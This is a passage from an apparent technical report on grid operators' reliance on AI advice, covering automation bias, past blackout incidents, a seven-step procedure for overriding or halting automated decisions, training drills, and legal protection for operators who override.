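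*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reviews earlier research and finds inconsistent evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. It finds more consistent evidence that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. That would make operators most likely to defer in situations they have rarely handled, where a tool trained on past data may also be weakest.

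### How checking turns into acceptance

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations describes how repeated correct advice can turn checking into routine acceptance. This happens even to careful people because checking rarely finds an error. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 500 recommendations, an operator sees ten per shift, and a proper check takes three minutes. The operator would spend, on average, 25 hours checking for each error found. After twenty shifts, or 200 recommendations, about 67% of operators (0.998²⁰⁰) would never have seen the tool make an error.

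An operator who checks a tool less after a long run of good advice is responding reasonably to experience. But the tool's errors are not spread evenly. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* explains that automated advice becomes brittle when its designers have left out a relevant condition, and no designer can foresee them all. A tool may therefore be right through months of ordinary congestion and then fail in an ice storm that nobody modelled. By then, the operator has learned to trust it from ordinary cases, which reveal little about how it performs in such a storm.

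Adding an explanation to each recommendation may not restore the habit of checking. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, summarises experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. People got better at telling good answers from bad when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. A grid tool might therefore show which lines the calculation assumed to be in service and when it last received each measurement. An operator who knows that a crew has just opened one of those lines can then see the conflict at once, whereas an explanation of why the redispatch is optimal gives them nothing to compare with what they know.

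### What accountability does

The evidence is mixed on whether people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. In a university thesis on accountability in work with automation, Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick among the studies in which accountability improved performance. In that experiment, people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

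Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they analysed the results afterwards. It is unclear whether feeling accountable made these pilots more careful or whether careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters' demand may have added little because pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives. The same could be true of certified system operators.

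Whether operators follow advice they doubt depends a good deal on what they think they will have to answer for. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that people who anticipate a third party's preferences can make worse ones. If a manager wants a new tool's usage rate to rise, as Swissgrid's project manager did, an operator can guess that accepting the tool's advice will be easier to defend than rejecting it. Making operators more accountable to that manager might then lead them to accept the advice more often.

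The EU AI Act's awareness duty on developers does little about such pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias also has motivational and organisational causes, which developers don't control. Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness helps, but the trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. If a grid company's own targets are part of the cause, its vendor cannot solve the problem for it.

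### Research in grid control rooms

From their sessions at TenneT, Koster and colleagues designed a sequence of steps for operators and an AI tool to follow at each time horizon. For an unplanned outage in real time, the operator looks at existing plans, restricts the problem to one region, lets the software optimise, and chooses a plan after one look at the results. During the day, the operator can go through several rounds, fixing part of a plan and asking the software to recalculate. The operator has several chances to catch an error in a plan made hours ahead, but perhaps only one in an emergency.

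Nobody gave the operators wrong advice to see what they would do, so the study can't show how often they would have followed it.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind this work, reports that checking takes effort because TenneT's operators use many separate tools and have to compare them by hand. The company's long-term vision, Hypervision, would combine these tools in one interface, potentially the only one operators use. This would save a good deal of work and probably prevent some mistakes, but it might also remove the separate displays that let operators notice when two sources disagree. A combined interface should therefore keep the original measurements within easy reach and mark where they conflict with the summary.

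Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues came closer to a test in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022). One participant worked through seven simulated grid problems over three part-day sessions in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with and without an early AI tool called ACAT. The tool recommended ways to prevent limit violations after the loss of equipment, and he was free to ignore its advice.

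He distrusted ACAT from early on, with good reason. In five of the seven scenarios he rated his trust in it at about 2 on a five-point scale, at least a point lower on average than his trust in the written operating procedures. ACAT recommended load shedding too often, and he solved every scenario without shedding load. It also identified locations by number, whereas operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it.

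Yet ACAT sometimes helped the participant. In one scenario he solved the problem with about half as much intervention on the grid as without the tool, although he took 918 seconds instead of 468. He had already seen that scenario once, so practice may explain part of the improvement. He still trusted the tool less than the procedures. His main difficulty was trusting the tool too little, the opposite of automation bias, though one person using a prototype can't show how common that is. Operators may trust a new tool with obvious faults too little, then trust the same tool too much after two years of good results.

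### Three emergencies

Real emergencies show how operators behave when the stakes are high, but none of the three below involved AI advice.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14 without its operators realising. According to the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated, American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, telephoned at 14:32 about a shared line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and did not follow up. American Electric Power called again at 15:19 to say the substation had confirmed the disconnection, and the operator repeated that there had been no alarms. Three major lines failed between 15:05 and 15:42. Another failed shortly before 16:06, and the collapse that followed cut power to about 50 million people. The task force's 2004 report found that shedding 1,500 megawatts around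 Cleveland and Akron before the last line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

The telephone calls show that the operator had evidence against the software and gave it too little weight. This resembles the students' omission errors, in that he took the absence of alarms as proof that nothing was wrong. It is weaker evidence of hesitation, because an operator who believes the grid is healthy has no reason to hesitate. The times and calls also do not show whether he felt any pressure to trust the system. Technicians knew that the computers hosting the alarms had failed, and had restarted them, but did not tell the operators, so part of the failure lay outside the control room.

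At 9:12 on 14 February 2008, a short circuit at a power plant led to the loss of about 2,800 megawatts of generation, starting an emergency for PacifiCorp in Utah and neighbouring states. According to White & Case, the company's grid operators warned the Salt Lake dispatch centre at 10:33 to prepare for load shedding and told it to shed 300 megawatts at 10:44, 92 minutes after the loss. The dispatch centre shed only 183 megawatts in about 14 minutes. Staff at FERC and NERC concluded that the company should have shed load promptly once its other remedies had failed to rebalance supply and demand. PacifiCorp agreed to pay $3,925,000 for 23 violations.

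The investigators judged the delay too long, but these times don't prove that anyone was afraid to cut off customers. The operators may have expected the other measures to work, or may have had no clear point at which to stop trying them. The investigators also found that the company wasn't prepared to shed load fast enough, and an operator may put off an order just because it will be hard to carry out.

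In the Kenzie Creek event, the Michigan emergency of 23 June 2010, American Electric Power tried switching instead of shedding load. This event is the most revealing of the three because investigators described what the operator said. PJM, the reliability coordinator, told the company that one of its lines was above its load dump rating. The companies' guidelines allowed five minutes to correct an overload that high. The company's operator argued that the line had exceeded only the lower emergency rating. According to White & Case, the company took its first action after 15 minutes, and the line stayed above the load dump rating for another 50. It was above the emergency rating for a total of three hours and five minutes.

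When PJM told the operator to open a particular breaker, he replied that he would put the request to his company's transmission dispatch centre. Staff there wanted to check with another dispatch centre. The operator asked a dispatcher how he felt about opening a different breaker, and later agreed not to open any more breakers until the dispatch centre's supervisor arrived. The regional auditor concluded that the operator had not shown the clear decision-making authority that the standard required.

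This is direct evidence that an operator waited for other people's agreement during an emergency, but it doesn't show why. He may have feared blame, believed that he needed consent, or thought that the dispatchers knew something about the breakers that he didn't. To tell these motives apart, investigators would need interviews, messages and evidence of how the company had treated earlier decisions. His caution also wasn't the only cause of the delay, since the company couldn't have shed load quickly anyway.

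The case also complicates any simple rule that favours whoever disputes a decision. The operator challenged what PJM told him about the rating, and according to the investigators he was wrong. An early, brief challenge would have done little harm if he had assumed the higher danger was real while somebody checked.

### When the operator is wrong

The students in Skitka's first experiment responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events with the aid, compared with 83.68 without it. Overall, its correct announcements helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. A company that taught operators to distrust such a tool in general could easily make the grid less safe.

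Overrides can also be worse than the advice they replace. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to recent striking events. Bail decisions differ from redispatch in many ways, including that an operator can often run another simulation before acting. But the same differences could plausibly explain why some operators override better than others.

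In one scenario of the ACAT experiment, the participant had the tool's advice and tested a plan that cleared every violation. When he moved to the console that stood in for the real grid, he left out one of the steps. He had no new facts about the grid, but he was confident that fewer steps would be enough. Some violations remained.

Operators are most likely to be right when they know something specific that hasn't reached the software, such as a field crew's telephone report. A measurement may also be wrong in a way that someone at the site can see. In December 2008, ERCOT directed Iberdrola Renewables to disconnect a Texas wind farm because faulty telemetry had caused confusion about its output. The farm was in testing and exporting only about 26 megawatts. Iberdrola didn't follow the directive properly and faced a penalty, but someone with an accurate reading could have told ERCOT before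 it issued the directive.

Operators also have an advantage when conditions fall outside those the tool's designers considered, although this is harder to recognise. The tool has the advantage in familiar conditions, when its inputs are good and the answer depends on calculating many flows at once. An operator who feels uneasy about a redispatch across twenty lines has reason to ask for another calculation, but less reason to replace the plan with an untested one. How strong the doubt must be to justify replacing the plan depends on how much harm would come from wrongly replacing it or wrongly keeping it.

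### What a procedure has to provide

Disputing a recommendation has to take less effort than it usually does now. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a new plan, some operators will accept advice they doubt. The screen should have an equally prominent button that marks the advice as doubtful and, where time allows, starts a fresh calculation. It also helps if the operator records a reason afterwards. Lumbroso describes a study of judges in Virginia who used their discretion in racially patterned ways when risk scores were identical. The judges didn't have to record their reasons, so nobody could examine the grounds for individual decisions, and the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study. Without recorded reasons, a grid company would have the same difficulty separating overrides based on local knowledge from those based on habit or dislike of the tool.

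A second opinion needs to draw on different information from the first. A colleague who looks at the same screen may repeat the same mistake, as the two-person crews did. The colleague could telephone the substation, read the original measurements, or run the older contingency analysis. For the same reason, an outside report that contradicts the software should prompt a check of the software. FirstEnergy's operators could have sent a test alarm after the first call.

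The procedure also needs a time limit on consultation. At Kenzie Creek, the guideline gave the company five minutes but didn't stop the operator from waiting for a supervisor. A better rule would let him consult anyone for the first two minutes, then require him to take the action that would be safer if the warning were true. This would help an operator who fears looking rash, because the rule would set when he had to act.

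Training should include wrong recommendations and missing alarms, since an operator may otherwise go months without encountering either. It should also include good recommendations that look odd, or operators will learn that refusing is always right in the simulator. Trainers can then count how often operators accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject good ones.

Managers should also count both in live operation and not set a target for how often operators accept the tool's advice. Acceptance can rise because the tool has improved or because people have stopped checking, and managers can't tell which from the rate alone. A more useful measure is what operators checked before they accepted or refused the advice, particularly when the tool turned out to be wrong.

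## Contesting or halting an automated decision in real time

A system operator who doubts an automated decision may have only minutes to act, so the procedure for disputing it has to be short enough to follow from memory. In the seven steps described here, the operator states the doubt aloud, checks it against one independent source, moves the grid to a safe condition if time is short, overrides the decision, halts the tool if the fault may recur, notifies the reliability coordinator, and logs the reason in one line. The procedure depends on written authority, and no step requires permission before a protective action. Most of the experience behind it comes from conventional software, which control rooms have used for far longer than AI.

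### A bad dispatch in California

On 9 November 2016, an operator at California ISO began to block a faulty automated decision within minutes but couldn't stop all of it. *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event* (Traweek, 2017) gives the timeline. The software that schedules power plants began to fail at 11:15 because its input data were inconsistent. At 12:23, a faulty run ordered 313 start-ups and too many shutdowns for the hour after 13:00. The software had no earlier results for that hour and treated the gap as a decision to take plants offline.

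The operator started blocking instructions at 12:30 and telephoned plants to cancel those already sent. Around 13:33, instructions to cut output by 2,500 megawatts over 12 minutes left California ISO short of power. By 13:45 the shortfall had reached 3,227 megawatts and the frequency had dropped to 59.834 hertz, below the normal 60. The reliability coordinator directed California ISO to shed 1,000 megawatts of load but withdrew the directive seven minutes later as emergency generation arrived.

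The operator's controls were inadequate. The automatic block didn't cover start-ups and shutdowns. An attempt to abort one instruction stopped its broadcast but still passed it to the market software, because the abort button works only until a review countdown ends. The operator's telephone calls also added to the imbalance, probably because the software kept using plans that the calls had changed.

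California ISO responded with training on the abort button. It also planned an emergency screen showing only the critical buttons and a software change to fall back on the last good solution when data are poor. Halting the scheduling function at 12:30 and holding plants to the last good solution might have spared the operator an hour of cancelling instructions, although that solution would already have been 90 minutes old.

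### Who does what

| Step | What the operator does alone | What needs a second person | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the doubt | Says what looks wrong and when they will decide | Nothing | Go to step 2 |
| 2. Check one source | Reads the raw measurements | Asking a field crew or a neighbouring operator | Treat the doubt as justified when the checking time runs out |
| 3. Make the grid safe | Chooses the action and does whatever the control room can do remotely | Action by a power plant, local dispatcher or crew | Choose an action that doesn't need that person |
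| 4. Override | Rejects the recommendation, or cancels or reverses the automated action | Withdrawing an instruction that somebody has already received | Offset its effect with equipment the operator controls |
| 5. Halt | Stops one function or the whole tool | Restarting it | Leave it off |
| 6. Notify | Calls the reliability coordinator and affected neighbours | Their confirmation that they have understood | Try the backup line, then send a written message; the action stands |
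| 7. Log | Writes one line | Nothing | No countersignature needed |

When the danger is immediate, such as when a line is about to fail, the operator can make the grid safe first and check afterwards. Overriding the advice is a separate step because rejecting bad advice does not relieve the overload that prompted it.

An operator can state a doubt about an automated plan in a few seconds: "The crew says breaker 12 is open and this plan needs it closed. I'll decide at seven minutes past." Anyone in the room who knows otherwise can then speak up, and an operator working alone can say it on a recorded telephone line. Control rooms already have similar routines. ERCOT's (2023) procedure for shift supervisors covers cases where a forecast shows too little generation but the software that commits power plants hasn't identified the shortage. The supervisor discusses the shortage with the operator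 responsible for the software, verifies that the software is using a reasonable forecast, and logs all actions.

The operator needs to check against a source that doesn't depend on the disputed data. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* (2024) describes a state estimator that kept producing solutions from power-flow measurements that had stopped updating. A second display fed by those measurements would not have revealed the problem. Someone at the breaker or a neighbouring operator with a separate meter at the other end of the line would be a better source. The operator can also check when each raw measurement last changed.

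Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention a design for an AI assistant that alerts operators in advance when it has low confidence in its action, which would give them more time to prepare. But a tool working from a wrong breaker position may still have high confidence, so the absence of an alert shouldn't settle a dispute.

Checking has to stop at a fixed time, which planners can work out beforehand. They take the deadline for correcting the problem and subtract the time needed to carry out the protective action, plus an allowance for one failed attempt.

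### Making the grid safe

A safe condition is one in which the grid holds up whether the operator or the tool is right. With an hour or more, the operator can usually reach it through conservative operation, which means running the grid with more margin than usual. That can involve lowering flows on important lines, bringing on extra generation, postponing maintenance and returning lines to service.

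If the operating state during a dispute has a name, an operator can declare it in one phrase and everyone can start on a prepared list of actions. The policies of Ontario's grid operator, IESO, include normal, conservative and high-risk operating states. MISO (2022), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, grades the condition of its own systems from 0 to 3 and gives loss of monitoring data as an example of level 2. A company could add "AI tool in dispute" to such a scale.

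When only minutes remain, reaching the safe condition may require load shedding. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, from MRO, the regional reliability body for the Midwest, says that reliability coordinators and balancing authorities typically start it, but that individual companies' system operators can always use it for local emergencies. MRO's *When manual load shedding is necessary* calls it a last resort, but adds that shedding a small amount early can prevent a larger cut after a failure. Operators can often rotate a wide-area cut so that no group of customers stays off for long. They can't always do this when the problem is local, because only certain customers draw power through the overloaded equipment.

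### Three-part communication

Several steps depend on a telephone call, and a misheard breaker number could cause the accident the operator is trying to prevent. Three-part communication reduces this risk. The sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) requires this for spoken operating instructions between two people, and FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards* made it binding in the United States. The receiver does not have to repeat the instruction word for word and may ask to hear it again.

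The standard also requires the sender to take an alternative action if the receiver doesn't respond or doesn't understand. An operator who can't reach the dispatcher for one substation should therefore turn to another substation, or cut the load remotely, rather than keep dialling. When one message goes to many recipients, the sender only has to confirm that at least one received it. One confirmation isn't enough when the message is that a shared tool has stopped, so a company should ask every recipient to reply.

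Repeating an instruction back shows that the receiver heard it, but not that the instruction makes sense. A plant operator can accurately repeat a mistaken redispatch. Nobody repeats back the instructions that software sends directly to power plants, so a faulty batch like California's goes out without even this check.

A question to a field crew isn't an operating instruction, so the standard doesn't require the crew to repeat it. The crew should still repeat it when the dispute depends on which breaker they are looking at. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, from a utility in Washington State, adds that, for switching orders, both people should identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are talking to.

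### Halting the tool and working without it

The operator should halt the function that produced a bad recommendation if the cause is still present, because the next recommendation may have the same fault. A wrong breaker position in the model, for example, can spoil every plan for that substation until someone corrects it. The operator can act alone to halt the function, but restarting it should require both the operator on shift and someone who maintains the tool and can explain what went wrong.

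One fallback is an earlier version of the software. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company whose generation-control software sent invalid instructions to power plants after a quarterly model update. The company went back to its previous model while it investigated. Its operators told their neighbours what was happening, cut pumping demand, and told power plants on group calls to raise output.

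Operators can also fall back on a simpler calculation. In NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020), a company that had lost its state estimator and contingency analysis asked its reliability coordinator to watch for dangerous contingencies. The company also made its own assessment with a backup tool based on the share of a failed line's flow that moves to each remaining line, such as the 40% in the earlier two-line example. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes a 37-minute failure during which operators still had the raw measurements and could shed load. They also checked with their reliability coordinator that the coordinator's own estimator was working.

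An operator who halts a faulty tool cannot rely on a duplicate of it as a fallback. In December 2019, a company updated its generation-control software at two fully redundant control centres. According to NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020), one modified line of code stopped a critical task at one centre and, four minutes later, at the other. A backup server running the same AI model would have the same weakness.

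An earlier version of the model describes the grid as it was, so it may not match the current network. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) reports that several companies' estimators stopped solving because a neighbour had changed its network and their models still showed the old layout. After going back to an earlier model, the operator should find out what equipment has changed since that model was made, both in the operator's own network and in neighbouring ones.

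Halting can be dangerous if it takes away information the operator still needs. This is a particular risk where one interface combines measurements, alarms and advice, as TenneT plans. The stop command should leave the measurements and alarms running. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) offers some reassurance. It covers 220 reported failures of energy management functions. The median failure lasted about an hour, and none led to the loss of generation, lines or customer load. But companies reported many of these failures voluntarily, and their operators could usually fall back on other tools. Operators who have come to rely on AI for most of their planning might cope less well.

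Operators also get out of practice. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that with less human oversight, people may understand less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. Swissgrid's experienced operators could probably take over from the autopilot today, but people hired after its introduction may never have done its work manually. A company in this position could have operators run the function manually for one shift a month. NERC recommends drills and real practice for when the energy management system and decision-support tools are unavailable.

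Neighbouring grids may also depend on the tool's output, sometimes without the operator's knowledge, so the halt procedure should list everyone who receives it. If the output freezes, a neighbour may take the unchanged value as a sign that the grid is steady. Telephones matter as much as software here. When the North American Transmission Forum (NATF) surveyed utilities about operating without their main control systems, the utilities ranked the ability to communicate first.

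### Schemes that act in under a second

Protection schemes can act before an operator has time to object, and an override button would often make them more dangerous. In Britain in August 2019, a lightning strike set off a series of generator failures. NERC's *Single Phase Fault Precipitates Loss of Generation and Load* (2020) reports a total loss of 1,878 megawatts, which lowered the frequency from about 50 hertz to 48.8. Automatic schemes then disconnected 931 megawatts of load, and the frequency began to recover as operators brought in more generation. Pausing the schemes to think would have risked a much larger blackout.

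These schemes can still be wrong, usually because of bad inputs or settings. NERC's quick reference guide describes a company that found a failing voltage sensor on one line and connected the protection equipment to a sensor on a nearby line instead. The temporary connection made the voltages on either side of an open breaker appear to match. The automatic reclosing system then rapidly closed breakers into a permanent fault several times. Nobody could have intervened between attempts, but the crew could have asked beforehand which automatic functions used that signal.

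A protection scheme may also work as designed and make matters worse. PDHonline, a provider of engineering courses, describes the 2011 San Diego blackout, in which overloads led a scheme to separate the city's grid from its northern neighbour. Nuclear units then shut down, and San Diego and part of Mexico lost power completely. The event lasted 11 minutes, during which the reliability coordinator issued no directives. Human judgement could have helped only before the scheme acted, so operators need a display that shows how close a line is to triggering a scheme.

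An operator who distrusts a remedial action scheme may have to reduce flows before taking it out of service, because planners sometimes allow higher flows on the assumption that the scheme will act. The reliability coordinator also needs to be told, because NERC requires it to monitor the status of these schemes. If a scheme appears to have operated incorrectly, the operator should keep it out of service until an engineer has examined it, provided the grid can run safely without it. The same should apply to AI controllers that respond to data centres within milliseconds.

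### A line at 108% of its emergency rating

Suppose a line is carrying 540 megawatts, which is 108% of its emergency rating. The rating allows it to carry 500 megawatts for four hours. The company allows 15 minutes to bring the load back to 500, and no power plant can respond that fast. An AI tool recommends opening a breaker in a nearby substation to send some of the power by another route. But a field crew has just reported that a different breaker there is open, while the tool's model shows it as closed. If the crew is right, the switching will overload the other route and cut off 400 megawatts of load for three hours, a loss of 1,200 megawatt-hours (MWh).

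The operator could instead shed 40 megawatts of load that the line supplies. Slower power plants could take over within an hour, so this would cost 40 MWh. If *p* is the chance that the tool's advice is wrong, following it costs 1,200*p* MWh on average. Shedding is better when

1,200*p* > 40, or *p* > 40/1,200 ≈ 3.3%.

This calculation covers only the cost to the public and leaves out what an override might cost the operator personally.

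A chance of one in thirty is low, but an operator without contrary evidence shouldn't assume the risk is that high. Suppose the model shows the wrong position for such a breaker once in 500 times. Following the advice then loses 2.4 MWh on average, far less than shedding does. Suppose also that crews misreport a position once in 50 times. In 10,000 such situations, the model would be wrong in 20, and crews would correctly contradict it in nearly all of them. It would be right in the other 9,980, and crews would mistakenly contradict it in about 200. So when a crew contradicts the model, the chance that the model is wrong is about 9%, well above one in thirty. If the operator has no time to check further, shedding is clearly better.

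An operator with time for a second check can do better still. If another independent source, also wrong one time in 50, agrees with the crew, the chance that the model is wrong rises to about 83%. If it agrees with the model, that chance falls to 0.2% and the operator can follow the advice. Checking and then choosing the better action loses about 6 MWh on average, compared with 40 MWh for shedding load at once. A source that merely repeats the model's data would leave the chance at 9%.

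These error rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If crews are wrong only once in 500 times, their report alone raises the chance to 50%, and a contrary reading from the second source lowers it to about 2%, which is close enough to the threshold for either choice to be reasonable. Nobody will do this arithmetic during an emergency, so planners should do it beforehand and turn it into a simple rule. For example, a report from a person at the equipment could outweigh the model until another person at the equipment contradicts the report.

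If the operator has 15 minutes, shedding load takes four, and the plan allows for one failed attempt, the operator can spend at most seven minutes checking before starting to shed (15 − 2 × 4). Four minutes is plausible, since even PacifiCorp's dispatch centre, which investigators criticised as slow, shed about 13 megawatts a minute in 2008.

The operator spends the first minute stating the doubt and up to six more checking it. If the doubt remains at minute 7, the operator orders the load shedding and rejects the recommendation on screen while the dispatcher carries out the order. By minute 11 the line should be back at 500 megawatts. The operator then halts the switching function because the model still has the wrong breaker position. The operator calls the reliability coordinator at about minute 12 and writes the log entry by minute 15. If the first attempt at shedding fails, the operator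 uses the last four minutes for a second attempt through another substation and postpones the halt, call and log entry.

### When the costs change

If only half of the disconnected customers' power comes through the overloaded line, the operator must shed 80 megawatts to relieve it by 40, and the threshold doubles to 6.7%. If instead the original 40 megawatts must stay off for six hours because the problem is local and the cut can't rotate, customers lose 240 MWh and the threshold is 20%. If instead the wrong switching would cause a loss of only 100 MWh, the threshold rises to 40%, and the crew's report alone would no longer justify shedding at the original error rates.

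Shedding may also come too late to prevent the larger blackout. If there is a 5% chance of this, the expected loss from shedding rises from 40 to 100 MWh and the threshold rises to 8.3%. Checking for too long makes that delay more likely, so the cut-off at minute 7 matters even when another call might settle the question. Megawatt-hours are also a crude measure of harm, because an hour without power is far worse for a hospital than for a warehouse.

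Overriding becomes the riskier choice when the tool recommends the cautious action. Suppose it recommends shedding the 40 megawatts, and the operator suspects that a faulty meter is overstating the overload. Following the advice loses 40 MWh whether or not the tool is right. Declining it loses nothing if the tool is wrong but 1,200 MWh if it is right, so the average loss is 1,200(1 − *p*) MWh, where *p* is the probability that the tool is wrong. Declining is better only if the operator is more than 96.7% sure that the tool is wrong.

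The operator at Kenzie Creek was in a similar position when he disputed which rating the line had exceeded. A statement of authority may protect an operator who declines because of reasonable doubt, but such doubt is a poor reason to decline here. When time runs out, the operator should take the action that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong, whether a person or a tool proposed it.

### How each step fails

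| Step | What goes wrong | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| State the doubt | The operator notices a conflict and says nothing | A crew's report followed by acceptance of the advice, with no query between them |
| Check one source | A colleague reads the same display, or the calls go on too long | "Confirmed" with no source named, or calls after the cut-off and no action |
| Make the grid safe | The order comes too late or achieves too little | Load shedding completed after the deadline, or 25 megawatts shed against 40 ordered |
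| Override | The cancellation doesn't reach the equipment | A plant's output still changing after the entry "cancelled" |
| Halt | One function stops while another keeps acting | New commands after the halt, or the same fault on the next shift and no halt recorded |
| Notify | The message goes out but nobody takes it in | No name or reply beside the message |
| Log the reason | The operator gives no reason, or writes it once the outcome is known | "Operator judgement" and nothing else, or an entry made hours later |

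Some of these failures are visible only when two records are compared. Accepting a recommendation without questioning it is normal when the advice is good, and it looks suspicious only when another record shows that a crew called two minutes earlier. The load-shedding entry is easier to check because, as MRO explains, each company has to report how much load it actually shed.

A useful entry for the example would be: "14:07 Rejected switching plan. Crew reports breaker 12 open, model shows closed. Shedding 40 MW."

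### Drills with wrong advice

Operators rarely have to shed load. Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response* notes that NERC found only one case of operator-initiated load shedding in 2024, after a failed dispatch in Wisconsin. Companies therefore practise it regularly, and MRO credits those drills with the quick response of the companies that had to shed load in the February 2021 cold spell. These drills train operators to carry out an instruction quickly, and drills without decision-support tools train them to manage when a tool is missing, but neither kind shows whether they would notice that a tool was running but giving wrong output.

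To prepare operators to contest or halt automated decisions, trainers have to include wrong recommendations without saying which ones they are. They can draw on real faults, such as measurements that stopped updating, a breaker in the wrong position, or a model update that corrupts instructions to power plants. Some sessions should include a dispatcher who doesn't answer or an abort button that the operator presses too late.

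Trainers can express the results as two rates. Suppose an operator sees 40 recommendations over several sessions, 8 of them wrong. If the operator accepts 2 of the wrong ones, the missed-error rate is 25%. If the operator also rejects 3 of the 32 good ones, the needless-override rate is about 9%. With only 8 wrong recommendations, one answer changes the missed-error rate by 12.5 percentage points, so trainers should pool results across crews before drawing conclusions.

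The drill also contains far more errors than real work does. If the live tool is wrong once in 500 times, and the costs are those of the overloaded line, this operator's mistakes would cost an average of

(0.002 × 0.25 × 1,200) + (0.998 × 3/32 × 40) ≈ 0.6 + 3.7 = 4.3 MWh

per recommendation. An operator who accepted everything would cost only 2.4. The more sceptical operator does worse because each needless override cuts off 40 megawatts of customers. If most overrides only mean choosing another redispatch at almost no cost, the figure falls to about 0.6 MWh and scepticism pays.

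Trainers should therefore record whether an operator rejected the advice and, if so, what they did instead. An operator who questions good advice, checks it before the cut-off and then accepts it has followed the procedure correctly and lost only a few minutes, so trainers shouldn't count this as a needless override.

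## Protecting the operator from punishment

An operator who doubts automated advice can be blamed for rejecting it and blamed for following it. Suppose a needless override costs the operator 10 units of blame, and following advice that fails costs 12. The units are invented and could stand for anything from a cold remark to dismissal. If *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, overriding costs the operator 10(1 − *p*) on average and following costs 12*p*. Overriding is the safer choice for the operator's career only when

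12*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10/22 ≈ 45%.

If the employer cuts the blame for a needless override from 10 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/13, or about 8%. That is much closer to the 3.3% at which overriding became better for the public in the overloaded-line example.

The operator can't know beforehand whether a mistaken override will waste money or black out a suburb. If the operator fears a penalty of 30 units for a blackout, the threshold for overriding rises to 30/42, or 71%. A policy that protects only harmless mistakes therefore leaves most of the problem in place.

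An employer can also make the mistake of protecting only operators who override or only those who follow. Operators who face no blame for overriding and 12 units for following have a personal reason to reject every recommendation. Cutting blame for both choices to a tenth leaves the threshold at 45% for an operator who considers only blame, but few operators do. If an operator also counts each 100 megawatt-hours of lost supply as one unit, the threshold in the overloaded-line example is 31% with blame at 10 units for overriding and 12 for following, and 10% with both cut to a tenth. The aim is to make blame for honest decisions so small that operators decide based on the harm to customers.

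### Three acts in law

Most whistleblower statutes protect people who report a concern. Fewer protect people who refuse an instruction, and those usually require the instruction to be illegal or physically dangerous. The law hardly addresses operators who override software during a shift, because rejecting a recommendation does not disobey a person and may not involve reporting anything. An employer that wanted to punish an override would call it poor judgement, and in nearly every American state it can dismiss someone for that unless a contract or statute prevents it.

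Nuclear workers have some of the strongest protection in American energy law. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and their contractors, from retaliating against employees who raise nuclear safety concerns. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints, and its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* explains how it applies the section.

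The employee must reasonably believe there is a violation or a hazard. They must actually hold the belief, and a reasonable person with the same training and experience could share it. They don't have to be right. In one of OSHA's examples, a machinist complained to colleagues that certain parts were defective. Tests found nothing wrong with the parts, but the complaint was still protected activity. Experienced staff, probably including certified system operators, may have to meet a higher standard than junior staff.

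A refusal to work can also be protected, and OSHA gives an example that would apply well to a control room. A worker at a nuclear plant sees dust at the site, learns that the night shift wore masks, asks for one and is denied it. The law protects the worker's refusal to continue if the worker honestly and reasonably believes the dust is dangerous. If a foreman then takes air samples, finds no contamination and explains the result, a continued refusal is no longer protected unless the worker has reasonable grounds to doubt the test. The worker also has to say what is wrong. A janitor who would only repeat that an area wasn't safe gave the employer nothing to investigate.

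Section 211 also puts most of the burden of proof on the employer. The employee has to show that the protected act was a contributing factor, meaning it affected the employer's decision in any way. The employer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without it. Retaliation includes dismissal, denial of overtime, and anything else that might deter a reasonable employee from a protected act. The statute doesn't protect people who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative.

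Few grid operators could use this protection. A utility that holds a reactor licence is a covered employer, but the operator's concern must relate to nuclear safety. Reactors draw power from the grid to run some of their safety equipment, so an operator who reports that an AI tool's redispatch would leave a plant with too little voltage has an arguable claim. An operator who reports that the same tool overloads a line into a suburb probably has no claim.

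### An engineer who refused

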